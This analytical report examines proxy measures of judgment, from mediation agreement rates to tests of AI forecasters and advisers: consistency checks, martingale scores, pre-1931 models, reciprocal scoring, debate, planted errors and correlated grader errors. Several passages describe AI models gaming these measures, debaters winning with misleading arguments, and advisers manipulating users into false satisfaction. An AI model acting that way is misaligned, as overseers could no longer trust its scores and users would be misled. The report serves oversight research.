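The Administrative Office of the Courts' *What Works in District Court Day of Trial Mediation* (2016) is based on small-claims sessions in four counties, including disputes over rent and contracts. Observers trained until they agreed with one another at least 80 percent of the time, then recorded each thing the mediator did, such as asking for ideas, summarizing feelings or giving an opinion. Researchers surveyed 269 participants before and after the session, telephoned them a few months later, and checked court records after 12 months. The same office's *What Works in Child Access Mediation* (2016)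 used this approach for 270 parents in custody disputes, with follow-up calls after about six months.

The researchers adjusted statistically for the parties' attitudes and behaviour, and for whether anyone had called the police. The table shows how greater use of each technique was associated with the results. "No clear change" means the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance.

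| Case type and technique | Agreement | Parties' views that day | Later results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small claims: asking parties for solutions | More | Felt better understood and less pressured | Fewer returns to court for enforcement |
| Small claims: time in private meetings | No clear change | Less satisfied, more pressured | More returns to court for enforcement |
| Small claims: offering opinions and solutions | No clear change | No clear change | Less satisfied with the outcome |
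| Custody: asking parties for solutions | More | Felt better understood | No clear change |
| Custody: reflecting feelings and interests | Less | Felt better understood | Parents cooperated better |
| Custody: directing the parties | No clear change | Felt less respected | More hostile court filings |

In small-claims mediation, asking the parties for their own solutions did well on every measure, so training on agreement would reward a useful habit. Agreement was much less informative about private meetings, or caucuses, and a developer who saw only the agreement rate would have had no reason to discourage them. Every extra 10 percentage points of the session spent in caucus multiplied the odds of a return to court for enforcement by about 1.8, though the true multiplier could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.8. At 1.8, the chance of a return in a typical case would rise from 35 to about 49 percent.

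The custody results are more worrying because the proxy conflicted with the goal. Mediators who spent more time reflecting back the parents' feelings and interests got fewer agreements, but six months later those parents reported a larger improvement in their ability to talk and work as a team. Combining this technique with asking for solutions still raised agreement, but by much less than asking for solutions alone (0.48 against 1.97 on the statistical model's scale). A mediator trained on agreement would therefore learn to ask for solutions and stop reflecting.

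Directing the parties included setting rules for their behaviour, explaining one side's position to the other, and taking sides. This technique had no clear effect on whether they reached agreement, but a one-point rise on the study's scale for it roughly doubled the odds that a parent would file a hostile motion within a year.

Participants' views on the day were not a reliable substitute for later results either. In the custody cases, parents whose mediators used more caucus time thought better of the mediator but became more hopeless about the dispute. In small claims cases, parties felt less well understood when their mediator had handled more cases in the previous year, but those cases returned to court less often. In both studies, participants who reached an agreement felt better that day, but agreement had no clear effect on any later survey measure.

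These findings call for caution. The researchers didn't assign techniques at random, and Charkoudian, Eisenberg and Walter call the design quasi-experimental in *What works in alternative dispute resolution?*, the journal version of the small-claims study. Mediators may have used a technique because a case was going badly in a way the adjustments missed. The follow-up calls reached only 42 percent of the small-claims participants and 43 percent of the parents. The custody study also tested five techniques, counting caucus time, against nine later outcomes. About two of those 45 tests would look significant by chance alone. Four did, but two of the four measured almost the same thing, the chance of a hostile motion and the number of hostile motions.

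Agreement in mediation gives some indication of whether a case will return to court. *What Difference Does ADR Make?*, by Charkoudian and colleagues, compared small-claims parties who used mediation or a similar process with parties who went to trial without it. Cases that settled in mediation were less likely to return to court for enforcement in the following year. According to the Resolution Systems Institute, which collects research on court mediation, the researchers offered mediation at random. The random offers make the comparison between mediation and trial fairly strong, but they don't show whether agreement itself reduces returns to court, because the people who reach agreement may be those who would have cooperated anyway. The techniques study also found fewer returns after agreement, though that difference just missed statistical significance.

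Agreement in court mediation seems to partly predict whether a case will return to court, but it is a much worse guide to which of the mediator's habits help or do harm.

### Objections to the Habermas Machine

Critics of the Habermas Machine object mainly to its goal. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that its design overvalues agreement, confines participants to a private space, and reduces their role to producing and rating opinions. On this view, people in a democracy need to argue with each other even when they end up disagreeing. Volpe thinks AI can help deliberation but, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, questions what kind of agreement a consensus-generating machine produces and whether it includes everyone's moral outlook.

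Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, makes a more testable objection in BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement and endorsement but not whether participants came to trust or respect one another. The machine may have found wording that everyone could accept while leaving the conflict as it was, creating what Sætra calls the "illusion of consensus". He also worries that people who see a machine as neutral will examine its statements less closely, which could also raise endorsement without improving mediation. Researchers could test this by showing people identical statements labeled as written by either a person or an AI.

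The Maryland results give some support to the objection about private communication, because the Habermas Machine works entirely by caucus. But the results come from disputes between people with money or children at stake, and caucuses took up only about a tenth of the average small-claims session in the follow-up group. They can't show what would happen among strangers who write opinions about the voting age and never meet.

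Tessler and colleagues reply to several of these points in their later essay. They say that private communication lets people speak without fear of being judged, and that participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. Participants usually felt they had influenced the result, and many said they had learned about other people's views. The researchers also stress that the machine's statements are nonbinding proposals for people to criticize and reject. They accept that face-to-face talk may build trust that their system can't, and they leave open whether a settlement can last without that trust.

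Participants' answers ease the concern about pressure, but they don't resolve Sætra's objection, because learning about someone's view is different from trusting them. Trust may not be necessary for every kind of settlement, though. In a comparison of Maryland misdemeanour cases between people with an ongoing relationship, summarized by the Resolution Systems Institute, mediation made a return to court less likely but changed attitudes no more than ordinary court proceedings did. In the custody study, by contrast, reflecting improved parents' cooperation but did not clearly reduce hostile motions. Trust and lasting terms are therefore separate goals, and each needs its own measure.

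Endorsement can also be defended as a minimum requirement, and this seems right for voluntary mediation, where a text that the parties reject settles nothing. But training for endorsement keeps rewarding the model for gaining more of it even after a text is acceptable. If the parties would accept any of four drafts, the developer has no reason to prefer the most popular one over the one they are most likely to keep. Requiring endorsement and rewarding something else would fit the argument better.

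Another reply is that people judge human mediators by measures that are no better. The human mediators in Tessler and colleagues' experiment had the same goal as the machine, and the participants they worked with didn't talk to each other either. The lack of exchange was a feature of the experiment, so it gives no reason to think a person would have done better under the same rules. The complaint about mediators who get a deal and leave suggests that the problem is common outside the laboratory too.

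These objections apply to human mediators too, but a flaw in the measure could change a model's behaviour much more. The Maryland small-claims mediators had handled about 31 cases on average in the previous year, and some also had training and professional rules that discouraged pressure. A model in training can go through thousands of scored disputes, and its only other guidance is its original training.

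### Better measures and what they cost

Measures that catch these problems already exist. Most of them need more time than an endorsement vote or more work from researchers.

| Measure | Problem it can catch | Wait | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the text for who must do what, and by when | Vague terms | None | Minutes of an expert's time per agreement |
| Asking parties whether they felt pressured | Pressure on one side | None | A short survey |
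| Asking about the other side before and after | Loss of trust or respect | None | Two short surveys |
| Coding what the mediator did | Harmful techniques | None | Trained observers at every session |
| Interviewing the parties later | Broken promises, regret | 3 to 6 months | Repeated calls, and many people don't answer |
| Checking court records | Collapsed settlements | 12 months | Low where records are electronic |
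| Asking people who weren't at the table | Costs moved to others | Months or longer | High, because someone has to find them first |
| Tracking whether fighting resumes | Fragile peace | Years or decades | Low per case, but there are few cases |

The Maryland researchers used most of these measures. In the custody study, an experienced family lawyer scored 76 agreements from 0 to 7 for how well they fitted the family, for example by naming the children or covering holidays beyond the standard list. Scoring agreements this way takes little time, but a model could learn to include children's names without tailoring the agreement any better to the family. The researchers paid $10 for each follow-up interview and called each person up to five times.

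Labeling a mediator's techniques should take much less work when the mediator is an AI system, because its sessions already exist as text and another model can label them, though people would still have to check a sample of the labels. Learning which techniques matter is harder and requires the slow measures, because any harm from a caucus or a clever suggestion shows only when someone compares it with what happened a year later.

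Court records are probably the most practical way to check whether settlements last in ordinary disputes. They don't depend on people answering follow-up calls, and a busy court produces enough cases to compare mediators. But they miss some failures. A tenant who can't keep up with a repayment plan may move out instead of going back to court, and a creditor may decide that a small debt isn't worth another filing. In both cases the record would show a settlement that lasted.

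## Ways to detect poor judgment when no right answer is available

Court records can show within a year that a settlement has collapsed, but poor strategic advice may never leave such a record. The reward for poor advice can rise during training while users stay satisfied. In Liang and colleagues' study, shoppers were satisfied until they learned what they had bought.

Checking with a second model may not reveal the problem either. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), models graded answers to hard exam questions without an answer key. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71 percent of a much smaller Qwen model's answers correct, and 67 percent of a large Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41 percent of the time and the Llama model 51 percent, so the judge ranked the worse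 model higher.

Researchers have developed several tests of judgment that don't require the answer to the question at hand. Some require no answers at all, and others use answers from history or from other people. Most work best on a model that hasn't been trained to pass them.

### Checking forecasts against each other

If a model gives a 60 percent chance that a ceasefire will hold and a 60 percent chance that it won't, at least one forecast is wrong, and we can tell before the outcome is known. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) turns ten rules of probability, such as the rule that these two chances must add up to 100 percent, into an automatic test.

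The test measures an inconsistency by the profit a trader could make from it. Suppose a model's forecasts for an event and its opposite add up to 120 percent. A trader could sell the model a $1 contract on each at the model's own prices, receive $1.20, and pay out $1 whatever happened. The test uses a simulated market whose prices move with each trade, so the guaranteed profit is smaller, about 4 cents in this case. The model fails when the profit reaches 1 cent, as it does with forecasts of 50 and 60 percent. Errors near certainty yield larger profits. Forecasts of 89 and 1 percent also miss 100 by ten points, but they give a profit of almost 6 cents. This makes the test useful for forecasts of rare disasters, where the Brier score barely penalizes errors.

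OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason, failed the negation check on 58 percent of question pairs from forecasting websites and 52 percent of pairs written from news stories.

Paleka and colleagues tested whether such failures reveal poor forecasting by comparing violations with Brier scores across forecasters built from eight models. A positive correlation in the table means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate. The table covers six of the ten rules and adds whether a model that answers 50 percent to every question would pass.

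| Rule | Correlation, website questions | Correlation, news questions | Always 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | Passes |
| A reworded question gets the same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 | Passes |
| If A implies B, P(A) is no higher than P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 | Passes |
| P(A and B) is no higher than P(A) or P(B), and no lower than P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 | Passes |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 | Fails |
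| The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | Fails |

The negation check, which is the easiest to explain, predicted accuracy poorly on the news questions. The conditional rules predicted it best on both sets of questions, probably because passing them requires some idea of how events affect one another. Part of the correlation between consistency and accuracy reflects general ability, since better models tend to do better on both. The individual figures are also uncertain because there were so few forecasters.

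A model that answers 50 percent every time passes seven of the ten checks without knowing anything about the world. A model can also pass all ten and be badly wrong. Suppose a ceasefire has a 10 percent chance of holding, and a model says 90 percent that it will hold and 10 percent that it won't. The two forecasts sum to 100 percent, but the expected Brier loss is 0.73, compared with 0.25 for saying 50 percent. A model with a coherent but false picture of a conflict could be consistent and wrong in this way across every related question.

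Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve a forecaster by making it consistent. For each question, their system generated logically related ones, had GPT-4o-mini forecast them all, and adjusted the forecasts to make them consistent with each other. This made the forecaster more consistent on the rules they applied, but did not reliably improve its accuracy or its consistency on other rules. They also warn that a model trained for consistency could game the measure. The easiest way to pass the negation check is to forecast one question and subtract that probability from 1 to get the forecast for its negation.

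Training on outcomes seems to work better than training on consistency. OpenForecaster became more consistent on some checks even though Chandak and colleagues never rewarded consistency. A developer could therefore reward outcomes, monitor consistency, and investigate any sudden rise in violations.

### Beliefs that move in a predictable direction

A reasoner who handles evidence well doesn't expect its beliefs to move up or down on average. Suppose an adviser gives a treaty a 60 percent chance of ratification and is waiting for a poll. It sees a 60 percent chance of a good poll, which would raise its forecast to 80 percent, and a 40 percent chance of a bad one, which would lower it to 30 percent. The average is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 30 = 60 percent, its current forecast. If the average were 70 percent, the adviser should already be forecasting 70 percent. Statisticians call this the martingale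 property.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used it to test whether models talk themselves into what they already believe. A judge model, GPT-4o, read each step of a model's reasoning and rated how strongly the text favoured a claim, from 0 to 1. The researchers then fitted a straight line,

change in belief = β₁ × starting belief + β₀,

and took the slope β₁ as the score. A score of 0.1 means that two beliefs 40 points apart will on average be 44 points apart after one more step. The more likely a claim seemed at the start, the more the reasoning favoured it, whatever the evidence.

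The study tested six models with three kinds of instructions on forecasting questions, on opinions from a forum where people invite others to change their minds, and on decisions about whether a conference should accept a paper. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations. It averaged 0.037 on forecasts, 0.086 on papers and 0.103 on opinions, so the problem was worst on opinions, where no outcome could correct it. Telling models to think critically barely helped, with an average across all tests of 0.072, compared with 0.075 with no instruction.

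On forecasting questions, setups with higher scores tended to have worse Brier scores. Setups with a score near 0 did slightly better than always answering 50 percent, and those near 0.04 did worse. He and colleagues could not show the same link for the paper decisions, which they attribute to noise in those decisions. The evidence that the score predicts accuracy therefore comes from forecasting, where developers need the score least because they can eventually check answers against outcomes.

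The score also depends on how GPT-4o rates the text. Its ratings correlated at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two people, on about 20 problems each. Random misreadings of the starting belief would lower the score, so they can't explain the positive results. But written arguments often become more definite toward their conclusion, and part of the score may reflect this writing habit.

A model can score a perfect 0 and still reason badly. A model that never revises its estimate scores 0, and so does one that always ends 10 points more optimistic than it began, because a constant drift changes the intercept, β₀, but not the slope. Training a model to lower the score could teach either habit. He et al. propose training on the score as a further test of the measure but have not tried it.

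### Models that stop at 1930

Questions about the past have known answers, but each new model's training data contains more of those answers, as Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) note in *Hindcast*. Researchers can avoid this by training a model only on old text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a model with 13 billion parameters on English books, newspapers, patents and court cases from before 1931. A researcher can ask such a model for a twenty-year forecast and score it without waiting twenty years.

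An early test of talkie, a language model with no knowledge of events after 1930, measured how improbable it rated nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. The improbability rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This is only a rough measure of foresight, because unfamiliar words would also make a description more improbable. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie rated a second world war unlikely and described 2026 as a world of steamships, railroads and penny novels. A few wrong predictions like these can't show whether its judgment is poor, since a careful person in 1930 might also have thought another world war unlikely. A proper test would ask for probabilities on hundreds of questions.

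The method could provide the missing test of whether training on short-range forecasts carries over to long-range ones. A developer could train such a model on questions that resolved in 1931 and 1932, then score it on questions about 1950.

Keeping later knowledge out of the training data is difficult. An earlier, smaller version of talkie could name the US president in 1936 and some of his legislation, and the current one has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts get in through misdated documents, or through introductions and footnotes that editors added later. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes both a model with an earlier cutoff and a set of historical events for detecting these leaks.

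Graders can also introduce modern habits into a model. Levine and colleagues used a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge talkie's answers while teaching it to follow instructions. Talkie's average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5, but after this training the smaller version wrote in numbered lists like a modern website.

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models represent the years from 1831 to 1930, found that models trained only on historical text did best when scored on the probabilities they assigned to possible answers. They fell well behind commercial models when they had to write answers. Historical models are therefore better suited to tests that measure probabilities than to tests of written advice.

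Another limitation is that most political questions about 1931 to 1950 depend on the Depression and the Second World War, so 500 of them provide far fewer than 500 independent tests. If a developer used these outcomes to reward a model, the model would have trouble fooling the grader, but it would learn what happened in those decades, so the developer would need to keep other decades out of training for testing.

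### Long questions kept out of training

The most direct test of long-range judgment is to record forecasts now and wait for the outcomes. Paleka and colleagues wrote 900 questions that resolve by 2028, in areas such as politics, science and economics, and built 3,000 consistency checks from them. Until the questions resolve, developers can score models only on these checks. Afterwards, they can compare early consistency with accuracy over several years, which nobody has yet done for these models.

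The method is sound if the developer saves the forecasts with their dates and keeps the questions out of later training. By 2028 the models that made the forecasts will be out of use, so the results will be better evidence about the training method than about any product on sale. The developer can learn something sooner by asking for a series of probabilities, such as the chance of a coup within one, two, five and ten years. If the two-year forecast proves far too low, that casts doubt on the ten-year figure.

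Once the questions resolve, the developer may want to train on them, since long-range outcomes are scarce. The questions can then no longer serve as a test, and replacing them takes years.

### Predicting other forecasters

Some questions will never resolve, such as how many deaths a policy prevented. Comparing forecasts of the death toll with and without the policy won't answer that question. The comparison has the same problem as the one in the peacekeeping example, because governments are more likely to act when an epidemic is bad.

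In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose asking forecasters directly for the effect of an immediate change in policy. They split forecasters with strong records into two separate teams and pay each person more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median. If everyone expects the other team to work hard and report its best estimate, the best strategy is to do the same.

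The researchers' first experiment on reciprocal scoring used questions whose answers they could check. People scored this way were about as accurate as people scored against the truth, and both groups were more accurate than a control group with no incentive for accuracy. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), an independent review, reports that the reciprocal scoring group was slightly less accurate than the group scored against the truth, though the difference was not significant, and that it spent as much time and consulted as many sources. The review also argues that the experiment was closer to a related method, which scores forecasters against a stand-in for the truth, than to reciprocal scoring.

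In the second study, superforecasters predicted one another's estimates of how 13 US policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. The two teams converged on a ranking that Karger and colleagues say still looks reasonable in hindsight. However, the forecasters were paid for agreement, so the convergence is weaker evidence than the first experiment.

The method has several equally stable outcomes, and only one is good. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say 0 without thinking, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful work. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. Karger and colleagues avoid the low-effort outcomes by assuming that at least one forecaster always works hard and that the others know it.

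Forecasters can also gain by matching an error they expect the other team to make. Someone who believes a risk is 30 percent but expects the other team to say 10 percent loses nothing by reporting 10 percent, and loses 0.04 on a squared-error score by reporting 30 percent. Similarly, private information improves a forecaster's score only if the other team has it too. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10 percent chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent.

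Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend the method for long-range risks as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores. It seems reasonable for experts with track records, whose reputation gives them a reason to work. It would be much riskier as a reward for language models, because two copies of the same model already tend to give the same answer, and training could raise their agreement further by moving both towards any number that is easy to guess. The developer would need a safeguard, such as mixing in questions that will resolve soon, scoring those against outcomes, and making sure that the model can't tell which questions are which.

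### Debate before a judge

In a debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question and a judge, who may know less than either, picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. They hoped that exposing a false claim would be easier than defending it. If one model recommends an embargo because a similar one worked within six months, its opponent can point out that the earlier embargo took six years. The judge then only has to check how long that embargo took, which is much easier than judging the whole recommendation.

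Debate works less well when the disagreement does not come down to something the judge can check. Two models may differ on whether a rival government would back down after an ultimatum, and a judge with no evidence either way will probably favour the more confident one. Debate also fails when both debaters share a false belief, because neither will challenge it.

He and colleagues' tests included debates between two copies of the same model. On forecasting questions, the debates' Martingale Scores were scattered around zero. Twelve of 18 were negative, and none differed significantly from zero. Step-by-step reasoning by a single model gave positive scores every time, so an opponent may stop a model from simply strengthening its first impression. On the paper decisions, however, all 18 debate scores were positive, 11 of them significantly so. The scores measure how beliefs moved during the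 argument, not how often a judge would pick the right side.

Using the judge's verdict as the reward trains debaters to win. If the judge picks the correct side 60 percent of the time, four debates in ten reward the argument for the wrong answer. Training makes both debaters more persuasive, but the judge becomes more accurate only if honest arguments improve faster than misleading ones. A judge who prefers long or confident answers, as human raters do in ordinary RLHF, would give misleading arguments an advantage.

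### Errors planted on purpose

A developer who can't tell whether a memo is good can still make it worse in a known way. They might change a base rate from 3 in 40 to 13 in 40, reverse a cause and its effect, or delete the clause a settlement depends on. A good grader should lower the memo's score and identify the fault. The developer should also include untouched memos, because a grader that finds fault with everything would catch every planted error.

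A developer can use the results to estimate roughly how many genuine errors there are that nobody planted. Suppose the developer plants 50 errors, and the grader finds 30 of them and 12 genuine errors. If the grader is equally good at finding both kinds, it found about 60 percent of the genuine errors, so there were about 20 and it missed about 8.

The weak point is the assumption that planted and genuine errors are equally easy to find, because errors that survive training against a grader are the ones it tends to miss. If the grader catches only 20 percent of the genuine errors, there were about 60 and it missed 48. Wen and colleagues tested a probe that succeeded with planted faults, but its success did not carry over to misleading code that came from training.

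Planting errors in a memo is a good way to find a grader's blind spots. If a grader never notices an altered base rate, nobody should trust its score for statistical reasoning. But a grader trained on planted errors would learn to find the kinds of mistake that someone thought to plant, and might learn to spot only the traces of editing, such as a figure that disagrees with a total elsewhere in the memo. A developer can guard against this by having different people write the errors for training and for testing.

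### Checking graders against the cases that resolve

Some cases eventually get answers, and we can use them to judge how far to trust a grader on the rest. Suppose a model reads 1,000 mediated settlements and predicts that 80 percent will last. Court records are available for 100 of them. The model predicted that 80 of these would last, but only 65 did. The simplest correction subtracts the 15-point error, giving an estimate of about 65 percent for all 1,000.

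The grader may improve this estimate less than one would expect from its 1,000 predictions. If 60 of the 80 settlements it expected to last did so, along with 5 that it expected to fail, the simple correction has a standard error of 4.8 points, the same as counting the 100 records without the grader. Even with the best possible weighting, the grader's predictions on the other 900 cases are worth only about 20 extra records.

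When a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the number of known answers needed by more than half, according to a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues cited in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026).

A developer also has to repeat the comparison for each model the grader evaluates. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that graders overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and understate the accuracy of stronger ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues recommend measuring the error separately for every pair of grader and model.

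The cases that resolve early may also differ from the rest. A correction based on small debts that came back to court within a year might not apply to a peace agreement. Reusing the same cases to choose a grader also makes the winner look more accurate than it is. If a developer tests 20 graders that are each right 65 percent of the time on the same 100 cases, the best will appear to be right about 74 percent of the time if their luck is independent. Once a model trains against the chosen grader, its answers change and the old correction may no longer hold, so the developer needs newly resolved cases after each round of training. This is expensive, but comparing grades with resolved cases remains the most trustworthy test here because a model can't change a court record by writing more persuasively.

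### When graders and models make the same mistakes

A natural response to an unreliable grader is to use several. If nine judges are each right 68 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right far more often than any one of them. Kohli tested this with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another on 1,000 examples, each labelled by 100 people.

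Simulated judges with the same error rates but independent mistakes would have been right about 94 percent of the time. The real panel was right 72 percent of the time, and its best member alone was right 71.8 percent. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the examples, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Kohli estimates the number of independent votes as

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

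where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and φ at 0.391, this gives 2.18 votes. Adding more judges of the same sort could never raise it above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

Even when the panel was unanimous, it was wrong on 29 of 319 examples. Some of those 29 answers may be reasonable readings that most people didn't share, since the answer key was a majority vote. Kohli got similar results on two other sets of examples, and more elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11 percent of the lost accuracy.

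*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found even closer agreement in errors. The study took 83 cases in which a cheaper kind of judge had been confidently wrong and gave them to three stronger language models. The median verdict of the three repeated the wrong answer in 82 of them, so a second opinion was almost useless in these cases. The overlap would be smaller on typical cases, because the study chose these for their errors.

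More capable models seem more likely to share mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance, and more accurate pairs agreed on their errors more often. Goel and colleagues found the same trend in 130 models, even when they compared only models from different developers. They also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, after allowing for accuracy. Both studies used questions with fixed options, so the overlap in open-ended advice could be larger or smaller.

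Shared errors weaken several of the tests above at once. Suppose most models overestimate how easily threats frighten rival governments. An adviser's forecasts about threats could still be consistent with one another. Two models predicting each other's estimates would agree, and neither debater would challenge the assumption. A model asked to plant errors in a memo would not include this one, and a panel of graders would approve the advice.

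If three such tests each miss 30 percent of bad recommendations and their failures are independent, 2.7 percent of bad recommendations will pass all three. If the tests all miss the same recommendations, 30 percent will pass. A developer can estimate where a set of tests falls between these extremes by running all of them on resolved cases and counting how often they fail together.

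## Relying on AI advisers and mediators in governance plans

Some plans for managing advanced AI count on AI systems that forecast, advise and mediate. Governments and companies may soon have to make decisions about AI faster than their staff can analyse them, and proponents hope AI tools will help them foresee dangers and reach agreements in time. Such a plan works only if the tools are as skilled as their scores suggest.

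### Proposals to build the tools early

In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) argue that some AI applications could reduce the risks that AI progress creates, and that people should build them early. Their list includes forecasting systems, negotiation tools that could help AI companies and countries find alternatives to racing each other, and AI treaty inspectors that could examine sensitive information without leaking it. They also hope that a trusted AI forecaster with a strong record would lead rivals to expect similar outcomes.

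Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue for haste because, when AI advances quickly, a few months can decide whether a dangerous capability arrives before or after the tool that helps control it. A group can often start building a useful tool without anyone else's agreement, whereas delaying a dangerous capability may require many developers to cooperate. They think around 30 percent of people working on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) should already be focusing on such tools.

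*Design sketches* (2026), also from Forethought, describes what such tools might look like. One would answer ordinary questions about the future with probabilities as good as a superforecaster's. Another would simulate hundreds of times how governments and other actors might respond to a possible policy.

Governments are already adopting simpler tools. According to ExecutiveBiz's *Agentic AI Use Cases in the IC*, a White House memo in June told US defence and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, and the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said the agency could not wait for a "risk-free approach". His deputy, Michael Ellis, said AI "coworkers" would help with drafting and editing but would not do analysts' thinking for them. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, has built a searchable assistant from transcripts and speeches. According to Investor.bg's *АІ може да анализира кризи,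 но не можа да договаря мир*, a Bulgarian version of a Bloomberg column, he says people can delegate work but not responsibility.

Some officials want AI to help with the bargaining itself. Kirill Dmitriev, a Russian envoy in the talks on Ukraine, said in November 2026 that Russian models could draft diplomatic agreements and adjust the wording to suit Russia's position, according to Gândul's *Emisarul de pace al lui Putin, Kirill Dmitriev, mizează pe inteligența artificială*. He did not say whether he had used them in the Ukraine talks. Minval Politika's *У Путина заявили, что ИИ помогает готовиться к переговорам* reports that he also stressed the need to check the output.

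In these uses a person makes the final decision, but a model's poor judgment can still shape the result. Its summaries affect which reports an analyst reads closely, and its first drafts affect which terms a negotiator thinks of.

### Why critics expect disappointment

Paul Christiano, who co-proposed debate as a way to supervise AI, made the main objection several years before these proposals. His *What failure looks like* (2019) compares two tasks. To get Bob to vote for Alice, a system can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice is different, because there is no quick way to tell whether the help was any good. Machine learning can search a great many strategies for the first kind of task, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't.

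He predicted that investors who wanted to change the world would end up surrounded by advisers who manipulated them into thinking they had. People would notice such problems for a while and improve the proxies, until fixing them also became too complex. There might never be a moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong.

Dai, a long-standing writer on AI and philosophy, applies a similar argument to strategy in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum. He argues that AI training needs huge amounts of data or fast, easily obtained feedback, and that long-range strategy offers neither. He therefore expects AI to speed up coding, science and the manipulation of people more than it speeds up strategy. He also thinks AI could make strategy worse by producing plausible ideas and convincing people of them without making real progress.

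Forethought accepts much of this, saying that tests on past events, consistency checks and comparisons with experts can't fully show whether a simulated scenario captures real dynamics or is just a coherent story. The simulations also depend on a model that acts as referee, and any bias in the referee would affect all of them. Both sides therefore agree that these skills are hard to check, but they disagree about whether people can collect good enough evidence before they start to depend on the tools.

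### What a passed test is worth

Treating a score on the training proxy as evidence of the skill is a mistake. A test result should change a planner's mind more if a system that had learned only the proxy would rarely get the same result.

Suppose a ministry thinks an AI adviser is equally likely to be capable or hollow. It uses a test that 90 percent of capable systems pass and 60 percent of hollow ones pass. If the adviser passes, the chance that it is capable is

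(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.60.

The ministry has learned very little. If hollow systems passed only 10 percent of the time, the same result would raise the chance that the system is capable to 0.45/0.50, or 90 percent. Capable systems do equally well on both tests, so the difference comes entirely from the hollow systems, which developers have little reason to study.

| Belief before the test | After passing the weak test (60% of hollow systems pass) | After passing the strong test (10% pass) |
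|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 69% |
| 50% | 60% | 90% |
| 80% | 86% | 97% |

The weak test is more informative when a system fails it than when it passes. A failure lowers the ministry's belief that the system is capable from 50 to 20 percent, because hollow systems fail four times as often as capable ones. The ministry could reasonably use the test to reject advisers but shouldn't use it to approve them.

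Passing six independent tests of this kind would raise confidence in a system from 50 to 92 percent. But if the systems that pass one test without the ability it is meant to measure also pass the other five, confidence would rise only to 60 percent.

Training on a test can also make the test less informative. Suppose half of the systems tested are capable, and 90 percent of those pass, compared with 10 percent of the rest. A system that passes then has a 90 percent chance of being capable. If a developer rewards passing during training, the pass rates might rise to 95 percent for capable systems and 80 percent for the others, which would lower that chance to 54 percent. A ministry that relied on the old figures would still believe it was 90 percent.

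Nobody has measured these rates for strategic advice. The closest measurements come from a study by Liang and colleagues, in which shoppers at first rated a harmful model and a helpful one almost the same. Satisfaction scores that similar should barely change a planner's belief about whether an adviser is helpful.

### How hollow tools could distort a plan

A shared forecast that is wrong can leave a group of governments more confident and less accurate than separate forecasts would. If ten agencies independently estimate the chance of a crisis, each with a typical error of 15 percentage points, averaging their estimates can cut the error to about 5 points. If all ten rely on one model with the same typical error, averaging doesn't reduce it. The agencies would also agree almost perfectly, so nobody would see the spread of opinion that normally warns of uncertainty.

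Rival governments might use models from different companies and still get advice with the same faults. Kim and colleagues found that when two models are both wrong on a multiple-choice question, they often choose the same wrong answer. It is uncertain whether this also holds for advice on a crisis, where shared errors could have serious consequences.

Imagine two governments in a standoff. Each gains 1 if it stands firm and the other backs down, gets 0 if it backs down, and loses 5 if both stand firm. Both advisers overestimate how easily threats work and put the chance that the other side will yield at 90 percent. Standing firm then seems to be worth

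0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4,

which is better than backing down, so both governments stand firm and both lose 5. If only one adviser had this fault and the other correctly predicted that its rival would not move, the second government would back down and avoid the clash. Shared faults don't always do harm, though. Language models also tend to cooperate too much in tests of strategy, and two rivals with that fault might settle more easily.

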